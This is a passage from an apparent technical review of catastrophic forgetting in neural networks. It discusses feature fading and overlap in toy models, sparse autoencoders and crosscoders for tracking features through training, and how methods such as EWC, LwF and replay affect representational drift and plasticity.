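Masip and colleagues tested these predictions by training the model on five tasks in turn, for 10,000 epochs each. The model compressed 80 features into 20 activations, and each task had five probes. In each input, 90% of the features were zero and the rest had random values between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the results over five random starts.

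The first comparison was between two extremes. In one, every task contained all the features, but each task's answers depended on only some of them. In the other, no two tasks shared features. As predicted, forgetting was worse when tasks shared features. Those features faded and overlapped more, and the old probes increasingly picked up features irrelevant to their tasks.

They then varied how many features the tasks shared and how similar the features' roles were. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks shared no features. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting depended on how similar the roles were. The table gives the share of performance lost on old tasks.

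| Role of shared features in later tasks | Loss with the old probe |
|---|---|
| Same | 0.21 |
| Uninformative | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.33 |

The uninformative features did slightly worse than the conflicting ones, although conflict is the worst case in the analysis of a single update. Masip and colleagues suggest that the network still uses a conflicting feature, whereas nothing maintains an uninformative one. This fits their explanation of why moderately similar tasks interfere most.

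In the same-roles case, a refitted probe lost almost nothing, so the forgetting came only from misalignment, and a new readout would repair it. The features had grown about 44% longer on average, and the old probes, which were fitted to shorter vectors, gave wrong readings. CKA stayed high throughout because the directions had barely changed.

When the features had opposite roles, even a refitted probe lost 0.16, although the features' capacity and length both rose. Masip and colleagues attribute the loss to a rearrangement of the features. The old probe might have relied on interference between two features canceling out, and the new task may have rotated them so that it no longer does. The old task then becomes harder to read even though each of its features has more capacity. A change in capacity is therefore not enough to determine what happened to a task that depends on several features.

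Adding probes increased overlap, fading and forgetting, as expected from the dimension count. Masip and colleagues tested this only with shared features because, in theory, separate features are under no pressure however many probes there are.

Depth weakens that protection. When Masip and colleagues added more linear layers to the encoder, shared features lost nearly all their capacity. The model also began to forget tasks with entirely separate features, though less severely. The features for these tasks kept most of their capacity and grew longer, so the main problem seems to have been misalignment, which a new readout could largely repair.

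In a one-layer encoder, each feature has its own column of weights, so training on task B doesn't change the columns for task A's features. In a two-layer encoder, all features share the second layer's weights, so training on task B can move task A's features even when the tasks have no features in common. If the first layer maps an old feature to a vector $h_A$ and a new input to $h_B$, then by the rule from the opening section, a training step on the new input changes the old feature's final vector by $-\eta\,\delta\,(h_B\cdot h_A)$, where $\delta$ is the error signal. The old feature stays fixed only if $h_A$ and $h_B$ don't overlap, and in superposition some features must overlap.

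Masip and colleagues expected depth to cause mostly fading, because any single layer can shrink a feature, while preserving its direction depends on all the layers together. The capacity of shared features did collapse, but the vectors of separate features grew, contrary to this prediction.

### Weak features in crowded directions

The feature-reader model receives its features directly and trains without replay. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied a toy network that has to extract its features from a mixed signal while replaying old examples. Each input contained only a few of 50 possible features. A fixed random network turned these into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a second one assigned the input to one of 25 classes. The toy network was given only the signal and the class. It had to compress the signal into nine activations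 in one version and five in another before classifying it. Each task used its own set of features.

Because they had built the signals, Wasilewski and colleagues could feed the network a signal containing just one feature and record the vector it produced. They call this vector's length $R$ the feature's representation strength. Its superposition strength $S$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the other features' vectors, measured along its direction. In these terms, allocated capacity is

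$$C = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + S}.$$

The faded feature from the earlier example has $R = 0.5$ and $S = 0.64$, which again gives a capacity of 0.28. Capacity is low when a feature is weak, heavily overlapped, or both.

Superposition grew over the sequence of tasks, with a brief dip at the start of each new task. It was also greater when fewer features were present per input, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' results. To see which features lost strength, Wasilewski and colleagues fitted a formula for the rate of change of $R$ from $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared in training. Features lost the most strength when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features persisted even when heavily overlapped, and in some cases more overlap was associated with slightly better retention. Overlap also did more harm soon after a feature first appeared than later.

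A weak feature in a crowded direction is already hard to read, and it is also the most likely to fade further. It would therefore make sense to replay examples containing such features first, as Wasilewski and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

The evidence for the exact formula is thin. The fitting method chose from polynomials in three quantities up to the tenth degree, which allows 286 possible terms. Different runs selected different terms, although Wasilewski and colleagues report that the signs of the main effects were stable. They measured only a vector's length, not accuracy, so a feature that rotated away from its readout without shrinking would count as perfectly retained.

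Replay also makes this result harder to interpret, because a strong feature may survive because the network keeps seeing old examples, rather than because its strength protects it. Running the same experiment without replay would distinguish the two explanations. Weak features faded even though the tasks had separate feature sets. This fits the depth result, since the random network mixes all the features into one signal and every task uses the same encoder weights.

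### What may not carry over to real networks

Both studies assume that each feature has a single direction, but some features in language models, such as the days of the week, take up more than one dimension. Rotation and fading have no obvious single meaning for such a feature, and allocated capacity would need a new definition. Masip and colleagues also question whether a feature that has faded a great deal is still linear.

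Both also generate features that occur independently within each task. In real data, many features occur together, and overlap between them can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the compressed representation was small, or when they used weight decay, related words ended up in similar directions, and the months formed a circle. "December" then helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". This overlap lowers both words' capacity in the capacity formula, although it makes them easier to recover.

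This kind of overlap could also cause a type of forgetting that neither toy model includes. The overlap helps only while the words occur together as they did in training. If a later task's data broke that pattern, the same vectors would start to produce errors even though they hadn't rotated or faded. Prieto and colleagues note that overlap helps less on inputs whose correlations differ from the training data's, but they didn't study continual learning.

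If feature vectors of equal length point in random directions, their average capacity is roughly $1/(1 + n/m)$ for $n$ features in $m$ dimensions. A small model may therefore reproduce the average capacity of a large one by matching the ratio $n/m$. The number of readouts is harder to reproduce, because the feed-forward part of a transformer layer usually has several times as many neurons as the activation vector has entries, and all of them read that vector. By the argument about probes, these neurons could leave no direction in which an uninformative feature is out of reach of training. Whether they do depends on how many of them receive an error signal during the new task, which the toy model can't show. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" even without a second task.

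The most practical obstacle to measuring overlap or fading in a trained network is that nobody has a list of its features, so they have to be estimated first. Both studies used features that were known in advance. Masip and colleagues fed them in directly, and Wasilewski and colleagues could generate a signal for any one of them.

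## Can features be followed through the training of a real network?

To follow features through a real network's training, researchers have to estimate them from the activations and then match the features at each checkpoint to those at the next.

### Estimating the features of one network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $a(x)$, it computes

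$$f(x) = g\big(W a(x) + b\big), \qquad \hat a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + c .$$

The first step gives each dictionary entry a strength $f_i(x)$. The function $g$ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest. The second step multiplies each entry's vector $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the vectors $d_i$ to reduce a loss such as

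$$\|a(x)-\hat a(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| ,$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a price for every entry in use. If this works, $d_i$ approximates the feature vector $\phi_i$ from the toy models.

When features overlap, the penalty determines which explanation the loss favors. Suppose a layer encodes three features with the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$, and an input produces the activations $(0.8, 0.6)$. One unit of the second feature explains these activations perfectly, and so does 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the third. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first explanation and $1.4\lambda$ for the second, so the loss favors the single feature. That is usually right when features are rare, but it is wrong for any input in which the first and third features occurred together.

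### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Separate SAEs for two checkpoints produce two unrelated dictionaries, and entry 40 in one need not correspond to anything in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary, introduced a way around this. A crosscoder takes in the activations $a^t(x)$ of every checkpoint $t$ for the same input, but computes only one set of strengths:

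$$f(x) = g\Big(\sum_t W^t a^t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t + c^t .$$

Each checkpoint has its own vector $d_i^t$ for each entry, and the loss adds up the errors and the prices:

$$\sum_t \|a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_t\|d_i^t\| .$$

Since the strengths are the same for all checkpoints, any change during training has to appear in the vectors. In the two-activation layer from the opening section, a perfect crosscoder would find one entry for the label and one for brightness. After the rotation (case A), both vectors would turn by 90 degrees. The label's vector would shrink to zero in case B and to a tenth of its length in case C.

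This design assumes that a feature responds to the same inputs throughout training. If a "wheel" feature gradually stops responding to bicycles, the crosscoder cannot represent that by changing the feature's vector. It has to use a second entry or reconstruct the activations less accurately.

### A vision transformer on five tasks

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to look for fading and overlap in a small vision transformer with six layers and 128 activations per image patch. They trained it on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks in this order: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and airplanes and ships. Each task had its own head, and they used no method to prevent forgetting. After the last task, they fitted a crosscoder with 192 entries to the five checkpoints, allowing six entries to be active at a time. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

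For each task, they selected the five entries with the highest importance and tracked them through the remaining tasks at the layer that feeds the heads. An entry's importance is the product of two quantities from their toy model: how well the entry predicts the task's labels and how strongly the task's head responds to the entry's vector.

Accuracy on each task fell as new tasks arrived. The researchers scaled all the vectors to length 1 before calculating allocated capacity to isolate overlap, and this normalized capacity stayed largely stable. Before scaling, an important entry's vector grew while the network trained on its task and shrank afterward, except after the second task, when lengths increased, probably because cats and cars use much the same features as dogs and trucks. The entries also remained active on later tasks' images, but their relationship to the labels changed. Many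 of them responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, which appear in every task and mean something different in each. In the toy model, features that stay active while their role changes are most at risk.

To test whether outdated heads were to blame, Masip and colleagues built a new head for each old task by adding up the entries' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the vectors had only rotated, this head should have restored the lost accuracy. It did so only for task 1 and helped the other tasks only marginally. They concluded that fading was the dominant cause, and that the heads responded less to the old features because the features' vectors had shortened rather than rotated.

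The test is weaker evidence for fading than it may appear. If all the important vectors had shrunk by the same factor and nothing else had changed, the rebuilt head would have given smaller scores but the same answers. The rebuilt head's failure implies that other signals in the layer had grown relative to the old features, or that the old features had shrunk unevenly. Also, as the previous section showed, reading features out along their own vectors doesn't work best when the features overlap. Refitting a probe on the old images would have tested directly whether the layer still held the information, but the comparison included only the original head, the rebuilt one and a random combination of vectors.

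When Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment with one head for all ten classes, the lengths fell less sharply, as did the head's response to the old features. Normalized capacity was more sensitive to new tasks, which suggests overlap. So even for this one network and dataset, fading seems to be the main cause of forgetting only when each task has its own head.

The capacity figures depend partly on the size of the dictionary. Capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its 128 dimensions, so the average over 192 entries is at most 0.67. A dictionary twice as large would halve that limit even if the network stayed the same. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

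### Has a feature gone, or only moved?

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, trained an SAE on a network's activations right after the network had learned a task. They then froze the SAE and used it to examine the network's activations on the same task's images after later training. They call the SAE's dictionary entries "concepts", but note that these only approximate the patterns the network actually uses.

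A frozen SAE stops working if the representation rotates. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that, for networks that started from different random weights, an SAE from one network reconstructed the other's activations worse than predicting their average would. After a fitted rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in language models from the Pythia family. Filus and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from the later activations back to the original ones, using the old task's training images, and ran the SAE both with and without the map.

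A concept counts as active on an image if its strength exceeds its average over the old task's training images. The analysis covers only concepts that are active on at least 5% of those images. Each can then meet one of these fates:

| Fate | What happens to the concept after later training |
|---|---|
| Retained | The frozen SAE still finds it active |
| Seemingly deleted | The frozen SAE no longer finds it active |
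| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | Not active even after the map, but a linear classifier on the later activations can predict it to some extent (F1 above 0) |
| Lost | Neither recovered nor decodable (F1 of 0) |

The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives it finds.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 and four training methods: plain training, EWC, LwF and DER++, which combines replay with a penalty for departing from the network's stored outputs. In the simplest experiment, the network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with a separate head for each task. The table shows the accuracy of the network's own heads.

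| Method | First task, right after learning it | First task, after the second | Points lost | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 26.4 | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 26.3 | 89.0% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 7.8 | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 0.5 | 95.3% |

EWC lost as many points as plain training and started about 20 points lower. Because its penalty has nothing to protect during the first task, the low start probably comes from the training settings, and the EWC network may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to EWC.

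The share of concepts that seemed deleted was highest with plain training and EWC, and lower with DER++ and LwF. The linear map recovered many of these concepts. On a second pair of tasks, each with 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, the map reduced LwF's deletions almost to zero. The map recovered the largest share of deleted concepts for LwF, followed by EWC.

Concepts that had become inactive were also easier to predict from the later activations under LwF and EWC than under plain training or DER++, even though DER++ kept most of its accuracy and EWC did not. Filus and colleagues infer that DER++ mainly preserves the network's outputs, while LwF and EWC better preserve its internal organization.

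Over a sequence of ten Tiny ImageNet tasks, deletions accumulated under every method, and the map reduced them throughout. The classifiers' ability to predict old concepts declined under plain training and DER++ but hardly changed under LwF. The researchers also fitted a probe to each task's original activations and reused it later. Without the map, the probe's accuracy dropped close to zero under plain training and EWC. The map restored much of the lost accuracy, though less after many tasks, except under LwF, where accuracy with the map stayed nearly constant.

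They also tried a three-layer nonlinear map in place of the linear one. It was usually slightly worse, and in the two cases where it did better, it restored only one to three more concepts. A modest nonlinear correction could not fix what the linear map missed, though a more flexible map might do better.

No concept was wholly lost in any of these experiments. This is weak evidence of retention, because a concept counted as lost only if its F1 score was exactly 0, meaning the classifier never correctly identified a positive case. If a concept is present in 5% of images, guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of about 0.09, which would make the concept "decodable". Some concepts in this category were clearly above chance, which is 50% for balanced accuracy. One had an F1 of 0.44 and a balanced accuracy of 88%, and another had an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 75%. Filus and colleagues acknowledge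 that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recoverability, and that partial loss can amount to forgetting in practice.

Like the probes of Hess and colleagues, the linear map might work well even on a network that had never trained on the first task. Without such a network for comparison, "recovered" means that the information is available in the later activations, not necessarily that the network retained it from the first task.

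This study's results may be compatible with those of the vision transformer study, even though one attributes forgetting to fading and the other finds mostly recoverable changes. A linear map can lengthen a shortened vector as easily as it can undo a rotation, so a concept that has faded in one account may count as recovered in the other. The map would fail only if the concept had faded into noise or into other features.

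### Features that come and go during pretraining

Language models are good subjects for crosscoders because some developers publish many checkpoints from a single training run. Studies of these checkpoints show how much features change without a task switch, but they don't measure forgetting directly because pretraining isn't a sequence of separate tasks.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features existed in the random starting network. Their vectors suddenly shrank and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, and until then the model was mainly learning how often words and pairs of words occur.

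Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, leaving their vectors nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly and stayed recognizably similar for the rest of training. Once formed, a feature usually lasted, with a vector above the researchers' length threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Simple features formed first, with those that respond to the previous word appearing mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

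The researchers tested whether a vector's length indicates the presence of a feature. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict when each entry was active, and compared the probes' errors with the vectors' lengths. The average correlation was −0.87, so the probes tended to have lower errors when the vectors were longer. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test can't show that the crosscoder's entries are the model's real features.

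A skill can persist while the features behind it change. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to a noun several words back. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to this skill and found that three features were each the largest contributor at different times during training. Removing a few tens of the top features was enough to disrupt the skill.

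Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found the same kind of turnover in three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time. For each entry, they estimated the effect $E_t$ of setting its strength to zero on checkpoint $t$'s preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total,

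$$\frac{|E_t|}{\sum_s |E_s|} .$$

Pythia's accuracy on these grammar tests rose from near chance after 128 million tokens (words or word pieces) to over 90% after 4 billion, and stayed level until 286 billion. New features continued to appear during the plateau. Early features detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans", while later ones detected grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. One feature, for the fragment "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It hardly mattered at the middle checkpoint, so a feature that stops affecting an answer at one checkpoint may matter again later. In BLOOM, which trained on many languages, features shared across languages gradually replaced detectors for single languages, especially among languages that use the Latin alphabet.

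### When a shared feature looks exclusive to one checkpoint

A crosscoder can make a feature seem to vanish when it has only faded. Suppose an entry is active with strength 1 and its true vector at one checkpoint has length $b$. If the crosscoder gives it length $d$, it pays $(b-d)^2$ in reconstruction error and $\lambda d$ in price. The total is lowest at

$$d = b - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or at zero if $b$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that faded from 1 to 0.15 would appear to have fallen from 0.8 to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage.

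They identified a second problem, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one feature with different entries for different checkpoints. A single common entry of strength $f$ adds $f(\|d^1\|+\|d^2\|)$ to the loss. Two entries, each with a nonzero vector at only one checkpoint, add the same amount, $f\|d^1\| + f\|d^2\|$. The loss therefore doesn't favor the common entry, and a feature that survived training can look like one that disappeared and another that emerged.

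To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take an entry that seems exclusive to model 2 and find the multiple of its vector that best explains model 1's activations:

$$\beta^1 = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f(x)\,d^2 - a^1(x)\|^2 .$$

They calculate $\beta^2$ the same way from model 2's activations. If $\beta^1/\beta^2$ is close to 0, the entry really is exclusive to model 2, and if it is close to 1, both models contain it equally. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

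They compared Google's language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chatbot training. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 entries exclusive to the chat model, most of which failed the test. A crosscoder that limits the number of active entries instead of penalizing their length avoided most of these errors, because two entries count twice as much toward the limit as one. They still couldn't tell whether an exclusive entry was a new feature or an old one that now responded to different inputs. In preliminary experiments, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features also tend to be active more often and to mix unrelated meanings, which makes them harder to interpret.

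Masip and colleagues limited the number of active entries and put only a very small penalty on length, so shrinkage was probably a minor problem in the vision transformer study, but they didn't test for it. Filus and colleagues avoided the issue by training the SAE on a single checkpoint. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, another preliminary report, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes a compromise between the two designs, which is to start with an SAE for the original model and then fine-tune its dictionary to follow the changing features.

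### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. A crosscoder can also split a feature by training period. Ge and colleagues found three entries that responded to long repeated passages, each during a different stretch of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such entry was present at any checkpoint, but the total number of these entries grew with the size of the dictionary. Someone who looked at only one of them would conclude that the model had learned the feature and then lost it. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare and mostly limited to features that are active often. Their penalty is also a sum over checkpoints, so dividing a feature between periods doesn't increase it, though it uses more dictionary entries.

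Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific entry takes over some of a general entry's inputs. For example, a "dog" entry might not respond to poodles because the "poodle" entry already includes the dog direction. A test of the "dog" entry alone would then miss part of how the network represents dogs. Masip and colleagues list absorption among the risks of the method, along with SAEs finding different features when trained with different random seeds. They say they have not tested how sensitive their conclusions are to variation in the crosscoder.

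The four studies that followed features through training checked different things:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Masip and colleagues | Four networks, with one crosscoder each | Whether a second crosscoder for the same network would agree |
| Filus and colleagues | Ten runs, six activity thresholds, four sparsity levels, five SAE batch sizes | Whether the results are as stable for methods other than LwF |
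| Ge and colleagues | Two more Pythia seeds, a GPT-2 model, another text collection, half as many checkpoints, several dictionary sizes | Whether individual features, and not only the overall pattern, reappear |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Three crosscoder seeds, pairs and triplets of checkpoints | Whether the same features receive the same interpretation each time |

Filus and colleagues ran most of their checks on LwF with two Tiny ImageNet tasks. This is a favorable case, because LwF's representations changed in the most easily reversible way. Most measures were stable, but the number of regained concepts varied more between runs.

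A vector's length can also be a poor guide to whether a checkpoint uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues removed entries one at a time and measured which of two checkpoints was harmed more. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the result had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their effect-based measure and 0.32 with relative length. The difference was smaller in most other comparisons, and length occasionally did slightly better.

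Dictionaries also leave out part of what the network encodes. Filus and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 60% of the variance in the activations, so up to 40% may have gone unexamined. In the Gemma comparison, over full responses, the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behavior as the part it captured. Much of what a dictionary does capture may not affect the model's predictions. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) weighted the concepts in seven models and fed the resulting reconstructions back in. Preserving a model's predictions took substantially less total weight than reconstructing its activations. A feature can therefore disappear from a dictionary without changing the model's answers.

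## How do methods against forgetting change what is inside the network?

Each method against forgetting keeps some part of the old network in place during training on new data, whether the weights, the outputs or the features. Everything else can keep changing, so two networks that perform equally well on an old task can differ a great deal inside.

### What each method holds in place

EWC holds the weights. After task A, it records the value $\theta^*_i$ of each weight and estimates how strongly the network's answers depend on that weight. Training on task B then minimizes

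$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2 .$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which is the squared derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over task A's data. A weight that barely affects the probabilities has an $F_i$ near zero, so it can change with little penalty.

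EWC's penalty approximates the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the old and new networks' answers on task A. At the old weights, the divergence and its slope are both zero, so the first nonzero term in its expansion is quadratic, with coefficients given by the Fisher information. The full approximation also has a term for every pair of weights, but EWC drops these because there are far too many to store, which makes it less precise. For example, if an output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 changes it, yet EWC penalizes both adjustments equally.

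LwF holds the outputs. It copies the network before task B, then runs every new image through both the copy and the current network. If $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are their scores for the old classes, the penalty is

$$\lambda_d\,\kappa^2\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{old}}/\kappa)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{new}}/\kappa)\big),$$

where the temperature $\kappa$ flattens the probabilities so that the less likely classes count for more. LwF needs no old data, but it compares the old and new answers only on new images.

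Replay trains on stored old examples with the ordinary loss. That loss doesn't depend on the old weights or activations, so the network's internals can change in any way that still lets it classify the stored examples. DER++ also stores the scores the network gave each example and penalizes the squared difference between those scores and the current ones. This may be why Filus and colleagues found that DER++ preserved outputs better than internal organization.

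### How far the representation drifts

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) compares drift under these methods most directly. Si and Qin trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, using plain training, EWC, LwF or replay with 300 stored images per class. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from task 1 through the network and compared each image's activations across checkpoints. They also replaced the usual normalization layers, which keep running averages of past data, so that outdated averages wouldn't be counted as drift.

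Replay kept accuracy on the old tasks high while the network learned new ones, but the activations for the same task 1 images at two checkpoints became steadily less similar the more tasks the network learned between them. This fits the neuroscientists' definition of representational drift, in which the internal code changes but behavior doesn't. LwF forgot more than replay but less than plain training, and its representation drifted at an intermediate rate. With EWC, the representation barely changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

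Si and Qin acknowledge that this isn't a fair ranking of the methods. They used a single, very strong EWC penalty, and a weaker one would probably have allowed both more learning and more drift. They also didn't match the methods on how much each remembered or learned. The replay buffer held nearly a quarter of ImageNet's images for a typical class, so the result may not hold for the small buffers discussed earlier.

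Replay produced the same pattern in a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries its activations forward. The network had 256 units and learned 18 cognitive tasks in turn, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or opposite to it. With plain training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay it was almost always at least 95%, but the correlation between a trial's activity at two checkpoints fell to 0.59 for checkpoints 17 tasks apart. The average activity of the units was the most stable (0.63), and the time course of individual units was the least stable (0.43). EWC and LwF did not learn these tasks reliably, so the methods can be compared only on the image classifier.

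Si and Qin then tested whether drift matters for learning by suppressing it during replay. They stored the activations $r_1(x)$ of task 1 images in the last two of the network's four stages, and added a penalty for moving away from them:

$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a\,\big\langle\, d\big(r_\theta(x),\, r_1(x)\big)\big\rangle ,$$

where $d$ is the squared distance relative to the size of the original activations. As $\lambda_a$ increased, drift fell and accuracy on task 1 stayed the same, but the network did worse on each new task.

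So the network didn't need to drift to remember, but preventing drift made learning harder. The penalty also forbids harmless changes, such as a rotation of the whole representation, which could explain much of this difficulty. Si and Qin note that another way of anchoring the representation might hinder learning less. For example, a penalty on changes in the similarities between images' representations would still allow rotations.

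### Why replay can look both stable and unstable

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues concluded that EWC and replay both work by stabilizing the higher layers. With a stronger EWC penalty or a larger share of replayed examples, those layers' representations before and after task 2 were more similar, as measured by CKA. Si and Qin found that replay lets the later layers drift the most.

Much of the difference comes from the measures. CKA ignores rotation, whereas Si and Qin's main measures compare an image's activations directly. Their CKA values for the replay network were 0.87 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints in the last three stages, and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The similarities between images therefore changed much less than the activations. The comparisons also differ. Ramasesh and colleagues showed that replay reduces change relative to unprotected training,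 while Si and Qin showed that a good deal of change remains.

Si and Qin give no CKA scores for plain training, so their results don't show how much of the stability was due to replay. They also used ordinary rather than debiased CKA on long activation vectors (25,088 numbers per image in the last stage), so chance similarity may have inflated the scores. In the first stage, CKA was only about 0.64 even between consecutive checkpoints, which doesn't fit the 2020 finding that the lowest layers barely change.

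### Drift in brains

Neuroscientists have found that the brain activity representing a familiar place, smell or action changes over days and weeks, even when the animal's behavior doesn't. Most models of this drift start with a network that has learned a single task, then keep training it or randomly change its connections. In Si and Qin's networks, drift came from learning new tasks while replaying old ones, with no random changes to the connections.

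In Si and Qin's networks, as in the brain, change accumulates with further learning, some stages drift faster than others, and the coarse organization survives. They present this as a sign that replay is compatible with biological drift, not as evidence that replay causes it. They haven't compared the rate or shape of the drift with recordings from animals, which would be a harder test.

### Abrupt change when new classes arrive

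Checkpoints saved at the end of each task don't show what happens between them. When old and new classes share one head, training on new images pushes those images' features away from the old classes' readouts. According to Masip and colleagues' analysis, this push should be strongest just after new classes are introduced.

In 2022, Caccia and colleagues proposed a version of replay, ER-ACE, to reduce this abrupt change. It leaves the old classes out of the loss on new images but includes every class in the loss on replayed ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) compared it with ordinary replay on class-incremental tasks. ER-ACE raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 18.3% to 32.2% in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and from 45.6% to 63.9% in a pretrained vision transformer. But on CUB-200, which contains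 photographs of 200 bird species, it lowered the transformer's accuracy from 64.2% to 56.9%.

### The stability gap

A network's performance on old tasks can drop sharply just after a task switch, even if it later recovers. De Lange and colleagues described this "stability gap" in 2023. Replay doesn't prevent it, probably because the old task's gradient is close to zero at the switch, so replay starts to counteract the forgetting only after the loss on the old task has risen.

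With a small replay buffer, the temporary drop in accuracy after a task switch is hard to separate from lasting forgetting. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) therefore used larger buffers, so that accuracy recovered after each switch. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) made the switch more gradual by raising the weight of new examples from zero, which substantially reduced the drop on five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks.

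*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same drop for all four reinforcement learning algorithms it tested. The drop remained when the researchers kept the replay buffer and the optimizer's internal state across the switch. They also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between two saved checkpoints. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed close to the checkpoints' level along the whole line, although it had dipped sharply during training. The dip was avoidable in these cases, because a path between the checkpoints kept the old skill.

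### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains on many tasks can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues brought wide attention to this problem in *Nature* in 2024. Loss of plasticity, like intransigence, leads to poor performance on new tasks, but it can develop even when training does not penalize change.

Early explanations of why networks become worse at learning new tasks focused on dormant units, which respond to almost no inputs. These units receive almost no gradient, so their weights barely change and the network has less capacity to learn. *SingularClip* (2026) describes two further causes. Gradients accumulated on old tasks can point in the wrong direction for the current one, and growing weights can slow learning. In a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, doubling all the weights halves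 the gradient. Each step is then half as large, and because the weights are twice as big, their relative change is a quarter of what it was.

Later work has weakened the case for dormant units as the main cause of plasticity loss. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites findings that the number of dead units doesn't reliably indicate how much plasticity a network has lost. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), language models with 12 million to 106 million parameters learned a sequence of languages. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the largest model. The smallest model also lost plasticity, but its share of dormant units didn't grow.

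*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when one task blends gradually into the next. Si and Qin suggest testing whether representational drift counteracts this loss. Their anchoring experiment can't show whether it does, because the anchoring penalty itself may have made new tasks harder to learn.

### Anchoring only some directions

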